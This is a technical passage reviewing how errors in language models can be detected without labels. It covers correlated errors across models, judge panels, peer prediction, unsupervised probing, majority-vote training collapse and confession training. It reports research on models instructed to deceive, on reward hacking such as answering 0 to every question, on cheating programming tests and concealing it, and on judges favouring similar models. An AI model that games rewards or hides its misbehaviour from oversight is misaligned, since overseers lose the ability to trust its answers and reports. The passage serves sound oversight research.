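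Outside tools can supply evidence that the model lacks. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that run code, search for documents or use a calculator, and then give the model the result. A failed test shows that something is wrong even if the model did not flag a problem, though the model may still misidentify the cause. This works only where a suitable tool exists, and a passing test covers only the behaviour that its author thought to check.

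## Comparing a model's answers with a second model's

A second model can supply evidence the first one lacks, but only if the two make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the majority output counts as correct. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software without known answers, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming they were right whenever they agreed. Both methods rely on the versions failing independently.

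*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification, which used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

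About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and some of these shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the slips peculiar to one programmer but miss the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, a second version is least likely to expose the errors that survive testing.

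In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They obtained 48 working programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

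Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

When the second model in Gorbett and Jana's method reads an answer, it assigns a probability to each token in a single pass, without writing anything. Cross-model perplexity, or CMP, combines these probabilities into one number:

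CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(token t)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the second model assigns to each token given all the text before it. A high CMP signals a likely error. Suppose "1942", the wrong answer in the earlier example about the Second World War, is a single token. CMP is 2 if the second model assigns that token a probability of 50%, and 100 if the probability is 1%.

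Cross-model entropy measures how widely the second model spreads its probabilities at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. Suppose the first model answers "1942". If the second model puts almost all its probability on 1941, perplexity is high but entropy is low. If it spreads its probability across many years, both are high.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. The advantage was much smaller on school maths, at 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a reference passage, the first model's entropy did better, at 0.78 against 0.75 for CMP.

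The next table compares the two signals with other methods, using only pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
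| Have the second model answer too, and compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model (10 samples) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the second model answer the question itself worked at least as well as either new signal on every benchmark, and far better on maths. It takes more compute because the second model has to write out an answer. The new signals are therefore most useful when a tester needs a low-compute first check on many answers.

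CMP stops being useful when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on trivia, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy reached 0.85. A correct answer in unusual words can also raise CMP and cause a false alarm. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the study didn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

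### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used a second model to find errors that the first repeats in every sample. The second model reads the answer, and a probe estimates from its activations how likely the answer is to be wrong. Another probe does the same with the first model's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

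A probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations detected the model's repeated errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, which means the smaller model's own activations added nothing useful.

This method needs answers already marked right or wrong to train both probes, and the researchers also used such answers to choose λ. Like other trained detectors, the probes work less well on a new subject. Training the probes on trivia instead of science lowered the combined score's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions.

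### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is meant to find the better answer when models disagree, by measuring how much each answer helps to predict the others. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the idea from research on how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check.

In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The correct answer is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. The person who predicts others' answers better is therefore probably the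 one who knows more.

For language models, the method uses a separate model, called the expert, to make the predictions. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer twice, before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read receives the score

ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the probability falls to 5%, the score is −0.69. The method adds these scores over all pairs of models. The totals can only rank the models and do not estimate how often any of them is right.

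Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that, under this scoring, no model can expect to gain by lying while the rest are honest, if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, which holds if the groups of models and experts are large and varied enough. Neither theorem covers models that agree to lie together.

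The theorems are about honesty, not accuracy. If a model's best estimate is that the small circle turns three times, 3 is an honest answer. That answer also helps the expert predict the answer of every other model that gives 3. The answer 4 can score better only if the expert can infer from it that other models will wrongly give the obvious answer.

In one test, Qiu and colleagues scored answers from three sizes of Llama 3.1 to questions in 85 subject areas, and the larger models received higher scores. In another, they told some copies of a model to answer deceptively and others to answer honestly. Peer prediction separated the two groups better when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored, and it still worked when those models were over 100 times the expert's size. A small model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were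 5 to 20 times its size.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores came from four copies of a model, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the false answers were in the minority and probably differed from the honest copies' answers. These experiments did not isolate the harder case of a mistake that most models share.

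### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the records of two public leaderboards to measure how often two models make the same mistake. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

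Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models will choose the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met might choose the same tempting one. Whatever the cause of a match, comparing the two models' answers will not reveal the error.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with that model were marked right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever that model had made a mistake.

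Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.36. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

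Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though each comparison was between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the rise. Training may first remove the mistakes peculiar to one model, much as Knight and Leveson suggested that testing first removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because accurate models will give the same right answer to a mislabelled question and all be marked wrong.

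Models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B, judging without an answer key, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, all nine judges in the study still gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves.

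### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much adding more models helps to overcome shared errors. The nine judges were models from seven families, and they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

The calculation starts with the variance of an average. If n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the real panel:

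effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a tester without labels would not know which judge was best, so the panel may still be the safer choice. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their votes with the Dawid–Skene method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

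Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than the rest, but far less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, compared with 28% of all the panel's answers. If the judges had been independent, about 0.01% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Some of the panel's errors are debatable, since the 100 people were split almost evenly on some items.

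*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) found a similar correlation in a panel of AI judges at Amazon that checked product information, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The panel's 21 judges were seven models with three prompts each. With an average error correlation of 0.36, they were worth 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

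Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat each of its judges and matched the final labels 95% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review if the panel agreed with the program that had generated it. They then had an expert check 400 of the accepted labels. The expert overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed and 12 of the 300 on which some had dissented.

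The 100 checks of unanimous labels found no errors, so the true error rate was plausibly no higher than 3%, well below the 9% in Kohli's study. The two panels had nearly the same number of effective votes, so that number alone is not enough to judge how far to trust a unanimous answer. The difficulty of the questions and any other evidence for the answer also matter. In the Amazon study, every label the expert checked also had the support of the program that generated it.

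### False agreement in 15 open models

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They tested whether a model accepted a claim in two ways: with the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked if the claim was true, and with a probe on its activations.

When any probability above 50% counted as acceptance, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this agreement came from a general tendency to say "yes". Raising the threshold so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did reduced false agreement to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

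The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. If errors had been independent, both text answers would have been wrong on 9.3% of false claims, and both probes on 5.4%. Correlation between errors added a similar amount in each case, 4.0 percentage points for the text answers and 3.7 for the probes. When the more accurate of two probes accepted a false claim, the other rejected it only 43% of the time.

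The consistency floor counts the cases where both models accept a claim and its opposite. The share of this false agreement that it caught varied widely, as the table shows for text answers at the 50% threshold and for two kinds of probe. A mean-difference probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe learns its own weights.

| Claims about | Text answers | Mean-difference probes | Logistic probes |
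|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 98% | 77% | 48% |
| Whether one text implies another | 71% | 21% | 39% |
| Answers to yes-or-no questions | 74% | 5% | 37% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 85% | 34% | 37% |

The high figures for text answers partly result from the same tendency to say "yes", since a model that accepts almost everything will often contradict itself. With the raised threshold, the floor caught 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text answers. It caught less for the probes, probably in part because they had been trained on both claims in each pair.

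Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With mean-difference probes, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing the correlation by a quarter lowers false agreement by about one percentage point, which a small difference in accuracy can cancel out. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

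Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 with both models' activations and did just as well with only one model's. Logistic probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90. When the researchers tested detectors on a dataset not used in training, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

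### Why one study found little overlap

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample. This is far below Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the two percentages measure different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of shared errors.

Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues start with all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. They also count an overlap only if the other model gives the same wrong answer every time. An invented example shows how both figures can be true of the same two models:

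| Of 100 errors that model A repeats in every sample | Number |
|---|---|
| Model B is right | 60 |
| Model B usually gives a different wrong answer | 16 |
| Model B usually gives the same wrong answer, but not every time | 14 |
| Model B gives the same wrong answer every time | 10 |

The overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure and 60% by Kim and colleagues' measure (24 of the 40 questions that both models get wrong).

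The tasks also differ. Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions with short written answers, which can be wrong in many ways. The leaderboard questions had a few fixed options, and Gorbett and colleagues' claims allowed only two verdicts, so any two models that were wrong about a claim gave the same wrong verdict. Llama 3.1 70B is also five times the size of the Qwen model, and a more accurate second model makes fewer errors that the first model could share.

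A small overlap also doesn't mean that errors are independent. If Llama made consistent errors on 5% of all questions, independent errors would overlap by at most 5%, and the 9.6% overlap would be about twice that. Unlike Tan and colleagues' percentage, the correlations in the other studies measure this excess over chance.

Tan and colleagues' denominator is more useful to a tester who wants to know what share of a model's errors a second model would miss, because it includes the errors that the second model would expose by answering correctly. But their 9.6% comes from a single pair of models, and it leaves out cases like the 14 in the table, where the second model usually gives the same wrong answer. A tester who asked that model only once would probably see the two models agree.

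## Training on consistency and on self-report

Most of the studies so far tested models that had not been trained to pass the checks. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without making fewer mistakes. ArbitrageForecaster showed a mild version of this. When it adjusted forecasts to obey the negation rule, they broke the rule far less often but became slightly less accurate.

Researchers train a model, or a small classifier attached to one, on a signal that needs no labels. They then use a hidden answer key to check whether the answers improved and whether the signal still separates right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve the answers but make the signal useless for detecting the errors that remain. Some methods reward a model for consistency, such as giving opposite verdicts on opposite claims or the same answer every time. Others reward it for describing its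 own behaviour accurately.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for a model's knowledge in its internal activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
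2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train the probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

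L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

Swapping the probabilities, so that "cats are mammals" gets the lower one, also gives a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore can't show whether a high or a low probability means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labelled answers, but they also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels.

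Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This suggested that a probe could find the right answer in a model's internal state even when the model gave a wrong one.

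### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "e", a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so this probe scores as well as one that detects the truth.

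The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers tested whether it would by adding a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of film reviews. The probe's task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

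A second experiment is closer to sycophancy. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. When the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, almost half of the CCS probes still learned it for the kind of question it applied to. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a tester without labels would have no obvious reason to prefer the ones that were right.

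Consistency may not have been the main reason CCS succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier observation that finding the direction in which the paired activations differ most works about 97% to 98% as well as CCS. This simpler method has no consistency loss and finds the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question. That difference is often which version is true, but it can also be which version matches Alice's opinion.

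*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in it. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them. The method can help only with features that form clusters, and it would weaken the signal for truth if the clusters happened to separate true claims from false ones.

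### Internal coherence maximisation

A set of labels can be consistent in a stronger sense if each one is easy to predict from the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a method on this idea called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for labels y₁, y₂ and so on, for questions x₁, x₂ and so on, that maximise

U = α · Σ ln P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled questions) − (number of contradictions)

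The model itself supplies the probabilities, and α sets their weight. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

Four claims illustrate how CCS and ICM differ: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling claims 2 and 4 true involves no contradiction, but neither does labelling claims 1 and 3 true, and CCS would have no basis for choosing between the two sets. ICM favours labelling claims 2 and 4 true, because a language model that has read claim 2 labelled "true" is more likely to label claim 4 "true" as well.

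There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks another question, gives it the label the model finds most likely and resolves any contradictions. If the score U rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, to help the search escape from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

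Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the finished labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of the same models trained on supplied labels.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer correct? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
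| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

One human judge labelled each pair of chatbot replies, which may be why ICM beat the supplied labels. People were right on only 60% of the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught the model. The result on TruthfulQA is striking because its questions target common misconceptions, and repeated sampling barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on them.

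The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and used the result to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average, this version scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude Opus 4, so they are another model's ratings, which may not always match correctness.

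### Where coherent labels go wrong

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They asked the model which of two poems was better, and the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not treat mentioning the sun as part of what makes a poem good. Its labels would still have been coherent, since they would have reflected some other standard of quality. A user who wanted poems about the sun could not have learned from the coherence score that ICM had used a different standard.

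The logical rules contributed less than one might expect from the method's name. On TruthfulQA, removing them made the results only moderately worse. They mattered more for chatbot replies. Without them, the method almost always gave every pair the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until those labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels did better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of ICM's mistakes also fit that understanding and would be hard to find, because the model would predict them from the other labels as confidently as it predicts the correct ones.

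*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the original model gives to a set of behaviours, and shows that optimising it helps when the model already approximates the process that generates the true answers well. This condition can explain both the success on TruthfulQA and the failure on poems. But checking whether it holds on a new task would normally require labels from that task.

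*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, have a definite answer to every question, and lack any feature more prominent than truth. The researchers removed these advantages one at a time and tested CCS and several other methods. They did not test ICM itself, but they included a substitute that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

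In one test, the methods had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two. When the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the question in the prompt was whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

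The methods performed poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when the training data was unbalanced. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the bigger of two models, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. A few easy labels from an unrelated subject were sometimes more useful than many unlabelled examples of the actual task.

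Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Every method that lacked the relevant labels was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, so a user who trusted only confident verdicts would have accepted many verdicts on questions with no correct answer. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people choose these methods when they have no labels to test them with.

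### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For maths, the reward usually comes from an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a majority vote. They sampled 32 answers to each question and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the most common one and 0 to the rest.

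With two of three sets of training problems, this method brought a 7-billion-parameter model roughly level with the best results of training with the real answers, on competition problems it had not trained on. With the third, harder set, accuracy rose just as quickly, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The average reward jumped at the same moment, because the model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question, so its answers to each question agreed almost perfectly.

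*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. In one, the model has to work out how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and its working arrives at the correct 68.4 grams. In another, it has to find the top speed of a wheel, and its working reaches the correct formula. But its final answer to both questions is 0, and because every sample gives that answer, every sample earns the full reward.

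A tester could notice this collapse without an answer key, because unrelated questions should not all have the answer 0 and the model's working contradicts its conclusion. Judged by the share of votes for the winning answer, however, the model would seem more reliable than ever. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, but finding the peak reliably requires a small set of questions with known answers.

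### Tipping points and vote shares

Voting can also make individual errors permanent without such an obvious breakdown. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a question with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that the model gives the right one, and η the learning rate. If training on this question affected only this question, p would change at the rate

dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · G(p)

G(p) is positive when p is above one half, negative when p is below it and zero when p is one half. With three samples per question, G is 0.47 × (the probability that exactly two are right − the probability that exactly one is). If all three agree, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. At p = 0.6, G is 0.47 × (0.432 − 0.288), or about 0.07, so the right answer becomes more common. At p = 0.4, G is about −0.07 and the right answer gradually disappears. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly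 proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the favoured answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

An invented example with 1,000 two-answer questions shows how this would affect self-consistency as an error signal. At first, the model gives the right answer more often on 700 questions and the wrong answer more often on 300.

| | Before training | After long training |
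|---|---|---|
| Vote share of the right answer on the 700 questions | 80% | 100% |
| Vote share of the wrong answer on the 300 questions | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 68% | 70% |
| AUROC of the vote share for wrong majority answers | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The model has become slightly more accurate, but its 300 wrong answers now look exactly like its 700 right ones, so users can no longer tell which answers to distrust.

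### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The analysis above treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in a training batch of ordinary size, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest.

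The harm from wrong votes therefore depends on whether their effects add up. If 100 wrong labels all push the parameters in the same direction, their combined push is 100 times as strong as that of one label, but if the directions are unrelated, it is only about 10 times as strong. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so in a large batch their combined push overwhelms that of the scattered mistakes.

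Suppose a program randomly flips each reward with probability ε. A right answer then earns 1 − ε on average instead of 1, and a wrong one earns ε instead of 0. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so with 30% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size but points the same way. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards preserved the direction, but flipping the same share by a fixed rule based on response length did not.

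In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the mistakes in majority votes behaved like random ones. Apart from sampling noise, updates based on votes pointed in the same direction as updates based on the answer key. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update would still have made right answers more likely on 82% of them. This helps to explain an earlier result that the paper cites, in which training on majority votes raised a model's own majority-vote accuracy on a set of maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. For that accuracy to rise, training must have changed the most common answer to some questions, not just reinforced it.

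The match holds for single updates, but small differences can build up over a long run. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on real answers ended with more accurate majority votes. They expect voting to fail when many questions share an error, such as a widely held misconception, or when training returns to the same questions until mistakes accumulate. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, since it pushes the model the same way on every question.

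This condition is similar to the one for comparing two models. The danger here is that one model makes the same kind of mistake on different questions, whereas before it was that two models tend to fail on the same questions. A developer without labels can't easily measure either tendency.

### Making votes harder to satisfy

Some methods try to prevent the collapse by requiring agreement that is harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version. Three models trained on maths problems all declined sharply with plain majority voting, while training with rephrased questions stayed stable. The method penalises answers that depend on incidental wording, but it misses misconceptions that survive rephrasing, and a model that answered 0 to every question would still earn the full reward.

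Another approach is to take the votes from a different model. In the two-model version of the *Co-RL* equations, each model's majority answer determines which way the other model moves. A model whose majority answer is right can therefore pull the other away from a wrong one. If both favour the same wrong answer, each pushes the other further towards it.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and to intervene before a wrong majority takes over. According to the survey, such measures reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

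### The same answer with and without an opinion

Consistency training can also target sycophancy. A developer asks the model a neutral question and records the answer, then adds a user's opinion to the prompt and trains the model to give the recorded answer. No labels are needed because the model's own answer to the neutral question serves as the target.

If this works perfectly, the user's opinion has no effect, and the paired-prompt test finds nothing. But the neutral answers don't improve, so a model that was wrong on 200 of 1,000 neutral questions is still wrong on those 200, and it now repeats the mistakes whatever the user believes. Before training, some of those mistakes might have shown up as flips, as about a fifth of GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions did.

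The model may also learn a narrower lesson than the developer intended. BayesSFT, for example, reduced users' influence on the model but not third parties' influence. Or the model may learn too broad a lesson and become less responsive to evidence. One way to limit this is to train the model toward a target that changes with the evidence, as in BayesDPO.

### Confessions

A developer can reward a model for reporting what is wrong with its answers instead of for answers that look right. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues train a model to follow its answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it did what it was supposed to do. They reward the confession for honesty, and that reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

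The separation matters because a single combined reward could encourage a model to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose a model gets full marks on a programming test by cheating. If it lost those marks by admitting this, training would encourage it to hide the cheating. With separate rewards, the model keeps the marks and gets an additional reward for admitting the cheating. The cheating itself is still rewarded, so confession training is a way to find misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

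A confession fails silently when the model has misbehaved but doesn't report it. As with any detector, the most important measure is the share of misbehaviour it misses. That share can be high even if few tasks contain unconfessed misbehaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out two limits of training on confessions. It teaches one kind of report, an admission of error, and may not help with other questions about the model's behaviour. A model may also sincerely misdescribe what it did, because an honest report is only as accurate as the model's knowledge of itself. In addition, the confession comes from the same role as the answer, and models tend to judge their own work leniently in that role.

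### A separate observer inside the model

*Introspective Oversight*, a project with code from the AI research organisation Transluce, addresses these problems by adding an observer to the conversation, alongside the user and the assistant, to answer questions about the assistant. The observer and the assistant share the same model weights, but the observer refers to the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never receives the observer's answers.

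The researchers trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in two stages. The first used about 50,000 examples of two kinds:

- **Predictions.** The observer sees a user's message and has to predict something about the reply, such as its opening phrase. The correct answer comes from five replies that the assistant actually gave.
- **Hidden traits.** The assistant receives a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The observer sees the conversation without the instruction and has to answer questions about the reply.

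In the second stage, the observer reasoned before answering and earned rewards for accuracy. For some questions, it had to predict how often the assistant would show a certain behaviour if the prompt were different. The researchers changed the prompt, sampled ten replies and counted how many showed the behaviour. If the observer predicted a probability of p and the measured rate was y, its reward was 1 − (p − y)². Throughout both stages, extra training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

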